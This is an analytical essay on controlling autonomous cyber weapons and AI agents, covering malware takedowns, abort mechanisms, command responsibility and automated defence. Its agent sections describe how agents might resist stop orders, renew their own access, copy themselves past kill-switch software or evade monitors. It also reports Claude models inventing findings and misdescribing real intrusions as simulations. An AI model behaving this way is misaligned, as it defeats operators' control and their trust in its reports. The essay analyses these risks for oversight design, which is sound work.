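PlugX was an espionage tool. The United States says the Chinese government paid a hacking group called Mustang Panda to develop the version in question. In September 2023, the French security company Sekoia found a server that controlled infected computers, and French police had taken over the infrastructure by July 2024, according to Courthouse News. PlugX already had a command to delete itself, so the police did not need to write a removal program.

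According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*, the operation removed the PlugX malware from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States. The FBI tested the deletion command first, and did not interfere with the computers' normal functions or collect their contents. The authorities kept the operation secret until January 2025, The Record reports.

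The two operations had different legal authority. For Emotet, police acted on servers in their own territory, but their file ran on computers worldwide. The American affidavit stressed that foreign agents, not the FBI, had replaced the malware. Hasherezade and Segura call it a thorny legal question whether anyone should send code through a botnet, even with good intentions.

A federal court in Pennsylvania issued nine warrants for the PlugX operation, covering only computers in the United States. The first dated from August 2024 and the last expired on 3 January 2025. The investigators' authority lapsed unless a judge renewed it.

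Both removals worked, but slowly. About 16 months passed between Sekoia's discovery of the server and the end of the American operation. Investigators could move carefully because PlugX was stealing information. If a destructive tool had been about to act, they would have had to choose between sending an untested command and not intervening.

### Effects that are already under way

The duty to cancel an attack that proves unlawful is easier to carry out in full with a missile than with a cyber tool. Successfully aborting a missile in flight usually prevents the whole strike, while a cyber tool may have completed part of its attack on thousands of machines before the abort order arrives.

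For example, a tool might wipe ten machines a minute and check for orders every 30 minutes. If its operators take 20 minutes to realise that it has entered a hospital network, it may wipe up to 500 machines there before it stops. Halving their reaction time to ten minutes would only reduce that to 400, because the tool may still take 30 minutes to check for orders.

Stopping a tool can also be dangerous. If it has closed valves in a chemical plant, an order that only halts the program leaves the valves closed while the pressure rises. The tool has to return the equipment to a safe state first, using a procedure its designers have already tested. Similarly, aborting a program while it is rewriting a modem's memory may leave the modem unusable.

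Attackers can make an abort more useful by choosing reversible effects. If a tool encrypts a hospital's database and the attackers keep the key, they can stop the attack and restore the data. This is only a partial remedy, because the hospital would still have lost its records for a few hours, perhaps during surgery. Attackers have a duty to choose the means that spare civilians, which arguably favours a reversible effect if it would bring a similar military advantage.

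Some effects cannot be reversed, such as the destruction of a turbine or of data with no backup. For these, an abort is useful only before the payload acts. Users could require a new permission just before any irreversible step, even if the tool moves through the network without supervision. Nobody can give that permission to a tool in an isolated network, so users would have to give up either the irreversible effect or the requirement.

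### Who else can send the order

A researcher stopped WannaCry by registering a domain, and police stopped PlugX with a command its makers had built into it. In both cases, whoever controlled a particular address or server could stop the tool. Police used their own uninstaller against Qakbot, a criminal botnet, and the U.S. Department of Justice describes much the same method for Emotet, another criminal botnet.

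Armed forces would not want an enemy to be able to stop their tool by capturing a server. They could make the tool accept only orders with a digital signature that requires the operators' secret key. But outsiders then could not use a captured server to stop the tool if the operators lost the key, misjudged the situation or refused to act. WannaCry's stop signal had no such protection, which was better for civilians whose hospitals were under attack.

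An outsider who can send a tool an abort command may also be able to send it other commands. The servers that delivered Emotet's removal program had previously delivered ransomware and other malware to the same computers. An enemy who captured a military tool's command channel might redirect the tool to a new target instead of stopping it. Designers could reduce this risk by giving the tool a separate channel that can only stop it, with its own key. A third party, such as a neutral state, could hold a copy of that key, although few states would trust anyone else with it.

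Operators may also resist outside attempts to stop their tool. In 2024, American authorities disrupted a network of more than 200,000 infected consumer devices that a group known as Flax Typhoon had used. The operators tried to prevent the disruption but failed, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet*.

### AI agents on rented and captured computers

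Operators who run an AI agent's model on their own servers can stop the agent by switching those servers off. This is more reliable than sending an order to each infected machine, because it does not depend on the agent carrying out the order. The agent's programs may remain on the victim's machines, and simple ones that it has already started may keep running.

When an operation runs on rented computers, the company that owns the computers can also intervene. It can suspend the account, slow the computers down or, in an emergency, cut the electricity, though that could also disconnect a clinic or a bank that rents space in the same building. Large providers mainly check that a customer can pay, so they may not know what they are hosting until somebody traces an attack to them.

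When an agent runs on rented computers, the rental contract can serve as a permission that expires, since the agent loses the computers when the payments stop. But an agent that could earn or steal money, open accounts and rent more computers could renew its own permission. An operator who wanted to keep control would have to withhold these abilities, even though they would help the agent survive in a hostile network.

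An agent is hardest to stop when it runs on captured computers. The owners do not know they are hosting it, and the operators have no contract to cancel. If copies run in several countries, police in each country need their own legal authority, and the agent may move while they obtain it. Stopping the agent is therefore much easier before it spreads.

An agent can also undermine an abort in ways a fixed program cannot. Its operators may have told it to avoid detection and to keep working when defenders interfere, and from inside a network a genuine stop order can look like interference. Defenders may also be able to trick the agent with a false order hidden in a file it reads. An agent also needs a dependable way to stop on its own, which the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 lacked in one of the 2026 incidents.

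A written instruction to shut down on request is too weak for these conditions. As with lists of permitted machines, the check is safer in separate software that the agent cannot alter. That software would verify the operators' signature, track how long the agent's permission has left and end the agent's processes without relying on the agent to interpret anything. On a captured computer, though, a capable agent might copy itself without the software. Designers could make this harder by keeping part of the agent encrypted and having the operators supply a new key for each period of permission.

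If the operators cannot reach the agent, a second program could monitor it and shut it down when it behaves abnormally or shows signs of tampering. The monitor should be simpler than the agent, run separately and have greater privileges. Designers would probably have to set it to stop the agent in doubtful cases, which would end some missions unnecessarily. They would also have to define "abnormal" for a system that is useful partly because it does things they did not foresee. Researchers have yet to show that such monitors work reliably during a long operation against capable defenders, and no person could check the monitor's decision.

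## What operators and commanders must understand and answer for

An abort order is useful only if somebody notices that the tool has gone wrong, and an expiry date is useful only if somebody can judge how long the tool can safely run. Users therefore need to know how the tool behaves, what surrounds the machines it will act on, and how its actions are likely to affect people.

Boulanin and colleagues expect users to understand a weapon well enough to predict how it will operate in the circumstances and with what consequences, but not to know its inner workings in depth. An artillery officer can do this with firing tables and a weather report, without being able to derive the path of a shell. But shallow knowledge is often not enough when a system fails. Engineers call it "automation surprise" when a machine does something its users cannot explain, and this has contributed to many plane crashes.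 The more complex a weapon is, the more technical knowledge its users need, either their own or that of experts who support them.

### Who knows what in a cyber unit

The user of an autonomous weapon is often several people, as SIPRI noted in a 2021 study of such weapons and IHL. In a cyber unit, what they need to know is typically divided among at least five roles:

| Role | Can vouch for | Cannot vouch for |
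|---|---|---|
| Developers | The tool's design and test results | Whether the target network resembles the test network |
| Operators | Their instructions to the tool and what it has reported | Whether the reports are true |
| Intelligence staff | Who owned and used the target when they last looked | What has changed since, or how the tool will treat what it finds |
| Lawyers | Whether the attack is lawful on the facts they received | Whether those facts are right |
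| Commander | The military purpose and how much harm is acceptable | Most of the technical facts |

Each of these people can be right about their own part and the attack can still go wrong. Suppose a tool disables an army's stock-control program. The developers know that it also restarts the whole machine. The intelligence staff know that the same machine runs a program for dispatching ambulances. The commander asks the developers whether the tool works and the intelligence staff whether the army uses the machine, and both truthfully answer yes. Only someone who knows about both the restart and the ambulances can see the danger to patients.

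Some division of labour is unavoidable. Boulanin and colleagues recommend several people with clearly defined roles, citing research by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, who found that one operator cannot effectively monitor a weapon's critical functions, surroundings and technical condition at the same time. A cyber unit also needs someone whose job is to combine what the others know before release, and who can delay the operation if an answer is missing.

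### Relying on the tool's own reports

A commander who doubts what a missile's sensor shows can often compare it with drone footage, satellite images or a ground observer's report. An operator inside a foreign network usually has no independent source of information about it. If an AI agent reports that a server belongs to the navy, that report may be the operator's only evidence.

Agents' reports have been unreliable in real operations. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Claude frequently overstated what it had found and sometimes invented results. In one of the 2026 test incidents, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly said it was in a simulation while it was breaking into real systems. An operator who read only those statements would have seen no reason to intervene. These cases show that serious misreporting happens, but not how often a military agent would misreport.

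Operators can check a sample of an agent's findings, but a small sample is weak protection against mistakes. Suppose an agent labels 1,000 machines as military or civilian and gets 20 of them wrong. An operator who checks 50 at random has about a 35% chance of finding no mistakes. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the operator would need to check about 140. Even then, the operator would know that the list contains errors but would not have found most of them.

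The check also has to use information that did not come from the agent, such as earlier reconnaissance with a different tool, captured documents or the target organisation's public records. A second agent built on the same model is a poorer check because it may misread the same evidence in the same way. The operator can also ask for the raw data behind a summary, which guards against the agent inventing findings but not against the network's defenders planting false data. Stuxnet used similar deception at Natanz, where it showed staff recorded readings while it sabotaged their centrifuges.

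### Trusting a tool too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to assume that information from a machine is correct. Boulanin and colleagues report that operators monitor a system less closely the more reliable they believe it is, especially if they have other tasks or several systems to watch. A fairly accurate agent therefore carries its own risk. An analyst who has read 300 correct summaries has good reason to stop opening the logs behind them, and will probably miss an error in the next one.

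Trusting a system too little is also dangerous, because operators who have seen many false alarms may ignore a correct warning. Boulanin and colleagues attribute a number of incidents with automated air-defence systems to this kind of distrust, and give the example of Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner that the American warship *USS Vincennes* shot down in 1988. In a cyber operation, an operator whose agent has wrongly flagged 20 servers as belonging to hospitals might dismiss a later flag that is correct.

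Telling operators to be more sceptical would make them less likely to trust the tool when it is wrong, but more likely to distrust it when it is right. They need to know when it is likely to be wrong. An interface can help by showing how accurate each piece of information is likely to be, as researchers on human–robot interaction recommend, but someone must first measure the agent's accuracy in similar networks.

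### How US Army Cyber Command supervises its agents

The US Army already uses AI agents in its cyber force. The force's commander, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, said in October that a person was still in the loop for all of the agents' work (Ceder, 2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*). Each agent has the same work role as a human, and every team of agents checks in with the human team daily. Staff watch agents carry out routine tasks, and a governance board then decides whether an agent may continue a task unsupervised.

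TechRadar's *US Army trains AI agents for cyber missions as humans keep control*, from August 2026, adds that the roles include developer, data engineer, host analyst and exploitation analyst. An agent must qualify for its job before it receives missions. If it makes a mistake, staff correct its approach and send it for more training. Task Force Lexington, a unit of about ten people, handles the agents' training and technical needs.

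This cautious arrangement gives the command a record to base its trust on. However, a qualification designed for people may reveal less about an agent. A person who passes a test in network analysis can usually handle slightly different tasks and knows when to ask for help, but an agent may pass the same test and then fail on an input that any trained person would find easy. A new version of the underlying model could also behave differently, so the board, like legal reviewers, would have to reconsider its approval after an update.

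The training requirements that Boulanin and colleagues take from John Hawley, a specialist at the US Army Research Laboratory, apply to the people who operate the weapon. Hawley warns that an untrained operator is merely "a warm body at the system's control station". Training should give operators four things, and the Army's practice seems to provide some of them better than others:

- **Knowledge of how the system works and interacts with its environment.** Task Force Lexington appears to have this, and some of its members have received extra training from senior engineers. Ten people cannot supply it to every team that uses an agent.
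- **Understanding of its limits, including experience of when to trust it.** Daily observation and correction should teach this well, and this is the strongest part of the arrangement.
- **Readiness to handle the risks of using it on the battlefield.** Much of the reported work, such as hunting for intruders, protects the Army's own systems. It prepares staff less well for an adversary's network, where they know less and face deliberate deception.
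- **Familiarity with rare cases and with handling the unexpected.** Routine tasks produce few such cases, so an agent could earn the board's approval before anybody has seen it fail badly. Exercises in which an agent deliberately gives false reports would be a better test of the staff.

Boulanin and colleagues add that training must continue because people lose skills they do not practise. This could become a problem if the programme succeeds. Eubank said that an agent could complete in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. Reviewers cannot check such work by repeating it, so they depend on expertise they gained by doing similar work themselves. Lawrence (2026), in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*, reports that the task force has "mapped out" a whole Cyber Protection Team of agents. If agents took over most of the analysts' work, the next generation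 of reviewers would have much less practice.

The Pentagon is also changing what its cybersecurity staff learn. *Pentagon elevates AI as a 'fundamental requirement' for cybersecurity staff training* (Vincent, 2026) reported the new policy on 17 November. Wider knowledge of AI should help staff ask better questions, but a general course cannot teach them how a particular agent behaves in a particular network.

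The board approves kinds of task, so for an attack somebody would still have to assess the specific target and the people who depend on it. The board's method also requires staff to see what agents do, which would be hard with ECHOTRIBBLE, the offensive programme that Biddle reported, because its agents are meant to send back as little as possible.

### Whether ignorance excuses a commander

Boulanin and colleagues warn of a "moral buffer", in which users pass responsibility for the consequences to the machine. Criminal law may not let commanders do this. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are criminally liable if they fail to prevent or repress crimes by their subordinates. Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias apply the doctrine to autonomous cyber weapons in a chapter of the collection edited by Liivoja and Väljataga.

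Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court (ICC), a prosecutor must prove that a commander had effective control over subordinates, knew or should have known that they were committing or about to commit crimes, and failed to take necessary and reasonable measures. The crimes must also have resulted from the commander's failure to exercise proper control.

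The "should have known" standard in Article 28 matters most to a commander who did not understand the tool. The UN tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda required that a commander at least "had reason to know", meaning that some available information gave a warning. ICC judges have read Article 28 as also requiring commanders to find out what their forces are doing. Under that reading, a commander who never received a warning, and so might escape liability under the tribunals' test, could still be liable for failing to ask.

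Buchan and Tsagourias conclude that a lack of technical expertise is no defence for commanders. The Tallinn Manual likewise states that a wilful or negligent failure to understand cyber operations "is never justification for lack of knowledge". Commanders must learn what their weapons can do, how they make decisions and where they are unreliable. They must also scrutinise a weapon's reports instead of assuming they are accurate. If a tool has mistaken a civilian network for a military one in an exercise, or a security company has publicly reported a defect in it, the commander should have known of the danger. The same may apply to a commander who fails to install an available update that better distinguishes the two kinds of network.

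The court asks only what a reasonable commander would have known in the same position. Such a commander could not foresee every reaction of a highly adaptive tool, or everything it might meet in a closed network. A commander who looks into the matter properly and reaches a reasonable but wrong conclusion is not liable. But Buchan and Tsagourias add that a reasonable commander might not release a weapon that they could not control, reliably predict or test first.

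The "should have known" test prevents commanders from evading responsibility by using tools whose reports they cannot understand. If a tool lists its targets before striking and then attacks a civilian network, a court can infer that the commander knew. If the reports are incomplete or too complex to follow, the court cannot infer actual knowledge, so a test based only on actual knowledge might favor commanders who use such tools. Under the "should have known" test, accepting such a tool could itself be the commander's failure.

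### Whether software can be a subordinate

Command responsibility developed for relations between people, but Buchan and Tsagourias's argument depends on treating the weapon itself as the subordinate. They justify this disputed step on the grounds that the weapon, like a soldier, acts within a system of command and control.

One objection is that a program cannot have the guilty mind that most crimes require. Buchan and Tsagourias reply that the prohibited act is enough. They compare the program to a soldier who kills civilians but is not guilty because of a mental impairment, and whose commander can still be liable for failing to prevent the killing. Awkwardly, this reply could make a commander liable for a program's mistake when the same mistake by a person would create no such liability. An operator who honestly mistakes a clinic's server for a military one does not commit the war crime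 of intentionally attacking civilian objects, but a program that makes the same mistake would count as having committed it if the act alone is enough.

Command responsibility also requires effective control, meaning the practical ability to prevent or punish the crime. ICC judges have required this control at least when the crime is about to happen. A commander may have no such ability over a tool running in an isolated network months after release, so command responsibility would be weakest for the tools that are hardest to stop. Buchan and Tsagourias answer that the duty to control a weapon continues after release, and that built-in limits, such as a list of permitted targets or a short operating period, can count towards control. This helps with carefully limited tools, but they accept that a weapon pursuing a goal of its own outside the commander's framework would be beyond effective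 control, and the doctrine would then not apply.

When a commander learns that a tool is about to commit a crime, the usual measures are to reprogram it or shut it down. If neither is possible, Buchan and Tsagourias suggest that the commander may have to warn the enemy that the tool is in its network, because the enemy's technicians may be the only people who can still stop it. A warning would expose the operation, so commanders would have a strong reason to avoid tools that might require one.

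The doctrine can also apply to programmers. Those within the chain of command normally support the commander's control rather than replace it. Programmers outside the chain could count as commanders if they determine how the weapon operates in given scenarios, and could then share responsibility. Even strong influence is not enough, so the doctrine would probably not cover a company that only supplies the underlying AI model.

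Cyber tools can outlast the people who release them. Courts have held that new commanders are not responsible for failing to punish crimes committed before they took over. Buchan and Tsagourias disagree, because they see command responsibility as liability for neglecting one's own duty. They argue that if a new commander learns that a crime will result when a dormant tool activates, the commander must try to prevent it. New commanders can do this only if they have a record of where such tools are and what would trigger them.

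### When the person who released the tool is guilty

In another chapter of the collection edited by Liivoja and Väljataga, Abhimanyu George Jain considers whether the person who uses an autonomous cyber tool commits a war crime directly. The Rome Statute sets a higher standard here, since a court must find intent and knowledge to convict someone of attacking civilians or civilian objects. A soldier who knows that a tool will hit a clinic meets this standard, and one who has no reason for doubt is blameless. The difficult case is a soldier who suspects that the tool may hit a clinic and uses it anyway. Lawyers call it a "responsibility gap" when no one can be convicted in such cases.

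Jain thinks the gap is narrower in practice than in theory, because courts seldom have a confession and usually infer intent from what people did. The Yugoslavia tribunal, for example, found that the attackers who shelled a Sarajevo market in February 1994 had targeted civilians intentionally or recklessly, partly because there were no military targets nearby. A court could similarly look at what soldiers knew about a tool's record and what precautions they took. If any reasonable commander would have realised that a civilian target would be hit, the court may presume the soldier knew and intended it, unless the defence shows otherwise.

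This "must have known" test covers only the worst cases. ICC judges have described the required foresight as virtual certainty, a much higher standard than the negligence that suffices for command responsibility. Jain concedes that the inference blurs the line between intent and extreme recklessness, but doubts that a court can sensibly distinguish a soldier who is certain from one who is 95% sure.

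Repeated use makes it harder to judge whether harm was virtually certain. If an agent has a 5% chance of disabling a civilian machine in each operation, the harm is far from virtually certain in any single operation. Over 100 independent operations, the chance that it happens at least once is about 99.4%. A court would probably acquit the commander who ordered them all if it considered each operation separately, but might not if it considered the campaign as a whole.

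The results differ according to what the commander knew. The table assumes an armed conflict, an operation that counts as an attack, and a court that accepts software as a subordinate over which the commander had effective control:

| Commander's position | Direct guilt | Command responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Knew that the tool would disable a clinic | Yes | Possible, but direct guilt takes precedence |
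| Ignored reports that it confused clinics with military sites | Only if hitting a civilian target was virtually certain | Probably |
| Never asked how it chose targets | Unlikely | Probably, if a reasonable commander would have asked |
| Made careful enquiries, but the tool failed unexpectedly | No | No |

Prosecutors would also have to prove who launched the attack, which is often difficult in cyberspace. Jain points out that courts apply "beyond reasonable doubt" more flexibly than the phrase suggests, but does not present this as a good thing. The ICC also prioritizes large-scale crimes, so it would be unlikely to hear a case about an attack that closed one hospital for a day.

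For the remaining cases, Jain argues that holding the state or armed group responsible is more suitable than trying one soldier. Under IHL, a warring party can be responsible for unreasonable errors even when no individual had criminal intent, and the standard of proof is lower. Samuli Haataja, another contributor to the collection, adds that software's conduct remains attributable to the state that uses it, even when nobody foresaw what the software would do.

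Jain's example is the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. A committee reporting to the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor traced the mistake to failures in the targeting process and did not think the pilots or senior leaders should face charges. A cyber unit in which the developers knew about the restart and the intelligence staff knew about the ambulances would be similar. The argument is less persuasive if leaders kept those people apart so that nobody would know enough to object. A court applying the "should have known" test could hold that deliberate ignorance against the leaders.

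## Human supervision of machine-speed cyber defence

The case for letting software act without waiting for a person is strongest in defence, because the attacker chooses when to strike and how fast to move. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, said in March 2016 that the Pentagon would not delegate lethal authority to machines, except for things that go faster than human reaction time, such as cyber or electronic warfare. This exception covers both a program that disconnects its owner's laptop and one that disables a server in another country. Somebody may lose an afternoon's work if the laptop is disconnected by mistake, but disabling the wrong server could shut down a hospital or start a conflict.

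### How fast intruders and analysts work

Most of the available figures come from companies that sell security services and mainly concern criminals. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises break-ins that Google's Mandiant unit investigated in 2025. CrowdStrike (2026), an American security company, reported in February how quickly criminals move from the first machine they enter to another, and in August it added figures for the first half of 2026. On the defenders' side, Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (2026) surveys security teams, and *SherAgent* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies investigations at a large internet company.

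| Event | Time it takes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One criminal group hands its access to another | Median 22 seconds in 2025, over 8 hours in 2022 | Kutscher |
| Criminals move from the first machine to another | Average 29 minutes in 2025, fastest 27 seconds | CrowdStrike |
| Criminals take over an account and steal data | Under 5 minutes in one case | CrowdStrike |
| An alert waits for an analyst | Average 55 minutes, median 23 | Prophet Security |
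| An analyst investigates it thoroughly | Average 75 minutes, median about 45 | Prophet Security |
| An analyst investigates a high-severity alert | 10 to 20 minutes | Li and colleagues |
| An AI system investigates an alert | Under 4 minutes | Li and colleagues |

On average, an analyst therefore reaches a conclusion 130 minutes after the alert, more than four times as long as criminals take to move on. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different organisations, and teams presumably handle urgent alerts sooner. An analyst who started at once and needed ten minutes would finish before the average criminal moved on, but not before the fastest did.

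The 22-second figure is so low because the group that breaks in often installs the next group's tools during the break-in, which lets the second group start immediately. A minor alert may therefore be the only warning before a serious attack.

AI agents can also run many break-ins at once. On 31 August 2026, an attacker used them against PaperCut, a print management program. According to GreyNoise's *Agents Gone Wild*, the agents compromised 11 organisations in 26 seconds. Markovic (2026), in *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations*, reports that they took full control of an American high school's network seven minutes after getting in. They gained that level of control at only 12 organisations, and the slowest case took 144 minutes, so a prompt human response could still have limited the damage in some cases.

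Other intruders are slow. In Mandiant's data, the median intruder went unnoticed for 14 days, and the median in espionage cases was 122 days. When a spy has been in a network for four months, defenders lose little by taking ten minutes to decide how to remove them, and a hasty response might alert the spy.

Kutscher estimates that attackers exploit a flaw, on average, seven days before the software's maker releases a patch. For flaws with public demonstration code, CrowdStrike found that 88% of the exploitation it observed came within 48 hours of the code's release. Attackers may not need the code. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) quotes a programmer whose AI agents could find a flaw from a rough idea of what it concerned, before the public patch was available.

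Defenders take a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers already exploit, according to a Moody's study reported in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026). Having a person spend an hour approving each patch would add very little to that, so most of the delay must have other causes. Defenders also don't have to treat every flaw as an emergency. In July, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported that attackers had used only about 1% of the flaws AI had discovered.

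### The workload of approving every action

Suppose a defensive system proposes 600 actions an hour and a person needs three minutes to review each one. The reviews take 1,800 minutes of work per hour, so the organisation needs at least 30 reviewers who never pause. Even 30 are too few in practice, because proposals arrive unevenly and time lost in a quiet minute cannot be recovered in a busy one. If proposals arrive at random and review times vary randomly around three minutes, standard queueing formulas give these waits:

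| Reviewers on duty | Average wait before a review begins |
|---|---|
| 30 | Keeps growing |
| 31 | 2.4 minutes |
| 33 | 30 seconds |
| 35 | 10 seconds |

Attacks lengthen the queue because they produce many alerts at once. If proposals doubled for ten minutes, 35 reviewers would fall about 83 actions behind and need another 50 minutes to catch up. Keeping 35 people on duty day and night would take 147 full-time staff working 40 hours a week, not counting cover for holidays or sick leave.

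Few organisations have close to that number. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) describes a survey in which the average organisation had 4,330 alerts a day and seven people to handle them. They investigated 37%, or about 229 alerts per person, which leaves roughly two minutes per alert in an eight-hour day. A company that sells AI tools for this work commissioned the survey, but even if the true load were half as large, nobody could give each alert the 10 to 20 minutes that Li and colleagues found analysts need. At 15 minutes per action, the 600 proposals would require at least 150 reviewers.

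Organisations could have a second AI system do the reviewing. Li and colleagues built one that processed 53,849 real alerts and described the attack correctly in over 96% of the cases that people spot-checked. But the company's previous AI tool was right only 64.7% of the time, although its own reports showed a much higher success rate, so people still need to check the reviewing system.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested a language model's ability to review security alerts in a simulated company network. The model dismissed 90% of the false alarms, but also 31 to 44% of the real attacks. It dismissed more real attacks when attackers planted innocent explanations in the data it read. It did better when a fixed policy sent the riskiest alerts straight to people and let the model close others only when it was very confident. Under this policy, it dismissed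 none of the 25 attacks it had to judge in three simulated networks, but it dismissed four attacks in three new networks.

People can also reduce the reviewers' load by approving categories of action in advance. If such approvals covered 95% of the 600 hourly proposals, 30 an hour would remain, and five reviewers could spend ten minutes on each. A few more reviewers could handle busy periods and check a sample of the automatic actions. How reviewers spend their time matters more here than the total. Thirty reviewers who approve everything in three minutes would probably catch fewer serious mistakes than ten who concentrate on the doubtful cases, especially since people tend to trust a machine that is usually right.

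### Which actions need a person

The useful distinction is whose machines an action reaches, because that determines who suffers from a mistake and whether they agreed to the risk.

| Defensive action | Who suffers from a mistake | Suitable human decision |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking traffic or isolating one's own machines | Mainly the owner and the people it serves | Approval by category in advance, with review afterwards |
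| Patching one's own software | The same people, possibly for longer | Approval in advance for tested patches that can be undone |
| Acting on a third party's machine | Somebody who may know nothing about the attack | A decision each time, unless the owner has consented |
| Striking back at the attacker | People in another country, and possibly both states | A decision each time by someone with political authority |

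**Blocking and isolating.** Firewalls have blocked traffic for decades without anyone approving each connection. Vignard noted in 2017 that automated responses were already too fast for people to observe or control in real time. According to Haataja (2024), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*, the law allows states to use autonomous defences on their own networks and to block hostile traffic from abroad, because these measures cause no effects in another state. Blocking and isolating are also the most urgent actions and usually the easiest to reverse.

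When people approve automated responses by category rather than one at a time, each approval still has to be specific. A security manager might allow software to isolate any office laptop that shows two independent signs of intrusion, with the isolation ending after an hour unless an analyst renews it. The manager would also list machines that the software may not isolate until a person decides, such as those that control ventilators, dispatch ambulances or run a power station. The organisation has to keep the list current and should have staff on call for those machines at night.

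Later review is useful only if analysts can act on what they find. They need a record of why the software acted, the ability to reverse the action, and the authority to suspend any type of action that keeps producing mistakes. They should also check some of the cases in which the software did nothing, because reviewing only its actions can reveal laptops it isolated wrongly but not intruders it missed.

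A patch changes software permanently and can break a program that depends on the old version. An hour's delay seldom matters, so the organisation can test the patch on a copy of the system, then install it on a few machines before the rest. People can approve this procedure in advance for ordinary computers. For a hospital scanner or a factory controller, an engineer who knows the equipment should approve each patch, because a restart at the wrong moment could injure somebody.

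Attackers often work through computers they have captured, so the machine sending the attack may belong to an uninvolved third party, such as a dentist. A program that disabled the machine would stop the attack but harm the dentist. Defensive software can safely notify the company that hosts the machine, and that company can decide what to do. Direct action is acceptable when the owner has consented in advance, for example when a security company protects a customer's network under contract.

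Without consent, even a helpful intrusion may be unlawful. Haataja reports that France and Iran appear to regard any unauthorised entry into their systems as a violation of their sovereignty, while New Zealand does not regard every intrusion as one. A program would probably have to establish where the target machine is and which state's view applies before it could choose the right rule. The police operations against Emotet and PlugX relied on months of preparation and on legal authority in particular countries.

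### When a defence harms its owner

Automated defence can cause the kind of disruption it is supposed to prevent. In April 2010, an update led McAfee's antivirus software to mistake a core Windows file for a virus and quarantine it. Many computers restarted repeatedly, and some American hospitals postponed operations. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its security software and withdrew it after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million computers had crashed by then. Technicians had to repair many of them by hand, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights.

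In both cases, people had approved the updates, but the software then applied the same error to a great many machines before anyone could react. No AI agent made a bad decision in either case. Human supervision would have helped most before the full release, through a trial on a small number of machines.

The ordinary error rate also matters. The complete system that Canale tested still raised 5.8 false alarms a day in the first three simulated networks. If software had isolated a machine after each alarm, it would have needlessly cut off about six machines a day. An office could probably tolerate that if the machines were all laptops, but not if one were the server that handles all its orders.

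Designers can limit the damage from mistakes by capping how many machines the software may isolate without human approval. If an organisation with 10,000 machines sets the cap at 50 an hour, a faulty update disconnects 50 machines in the first hour instead of all 10,000. The cap also restricts the response to a real attack. If an intruder reaches 500 machines within minutes, the software isolates 50 and has to wait for a person to approve isolating the other 450. The organisation could set a higher cap for laptops than for servers, since it can do without laptops for longer.

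Attackers may also trigger an automated defence deliberately. If software isolates every machine that shows certain signs of compromise, an intruder can fake those signs on a payroll server and cause the software to shut down the defender's payroll. Keeping the rules secret helps for a while, but an attacker can learn them by watching how the software responds.

### Competitions and military trials

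The main public tests of fully automated defence were two competitions run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the final of the Cyber Grand Challenge in August 2016, seven computer systems competed without human help. Each had to find and patch flaws in its own copies of some programs, keep those programs working, and exploit flaws in its rivals' copies. Mayhem, built by the company ForAllSecure, won.

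Teams lost points if their software became slow or unavailable, so Mayhem weighed each patch against the disruption it would cause and left open some flaws it could have fixed. Haataja treats these choices, along with its decisions about which rivals to attack, as evidence that software can adapt its strategy in an unfamiliar environment. However, the environment was artificial. The programs ran on a simplified operating system made for the contest, and the designers knew from the scoring rules exactly how many points an interruption would lose. Hospitals have no agreed measure of the harm caused by an hour without records. Mayhem then entered a contest against human teams and finished last.

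DARPA's later AI Cyber Challenge, whose final ended in August 2025, used language models and real open-source software, and left out attacks on rivals. The seven finalists' systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws and supplied patches for 11. Patches took 45 minutes on average, and a task cost about $152. Team Atlanta, a group of universities and companies led by researchers at Georgia Tech, came first.

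These results make a good case for letting software write patches, since 45 minutes is far less than 87 days, but a weaker case for letting it install them unsupervised. The organisers tested whether each patch removed the flaw and left the program working. An ordinary organisation has to run these tests itself, on its own combination of programs, and may discover only after installing a patch that an old invoicing system depended on the behaviour the patch removed.

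Military work has focused on situations in which nobody can supervise. In 2019, a NATO research group published a design for a defensive agent on military equipment. Its example was a drone whose communications an enemy had disrupted. The agent would monitor the drone's computers, hide from hostile software and destroy it, mostly without human guidance. Haataja describes the agent's task as keeping the drone working. The agent acts on its own side's machine, so a commander can approve its actions before take-off. That approval has to cover the risk that the agent stops a program the drone needs to stay in the air.

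Australia's defence researchers have tested similar ideas in simulation. They invited teams to submit defensive agents to a series of contests called CAGE, one of which involved a network of drones. Simulation lets an agent make thousands of mistakes without doing real damage, but the designers of the simulated network decide what normal activity looks like. Canale found that this matters, with the complete system detecting 61% of attacks in the first simulated networks but only 17% of attacks of types its designers had held back during tuning.

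The US Army has gone further by using agents on its real systems, and its governance board in effect approves categories of work that the agents may do unsupervised. Published accounts do not include error rates, so outsiders cannot judge whether the board has chosen the right categories.

### Striking back automatically

In 2014 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, described an agency programme called MonsterMind. It was supposed to detect foreign attacks on American networks and block them automatically. Snowden alleged that it could also strike back at the source without human involvement. Vignard quotes a later article in which Snowden warned that an error in such a system could lead to an accidental war. The strike-back function remains an allegation, but the risk he described applies to any system that can strike back automatically.

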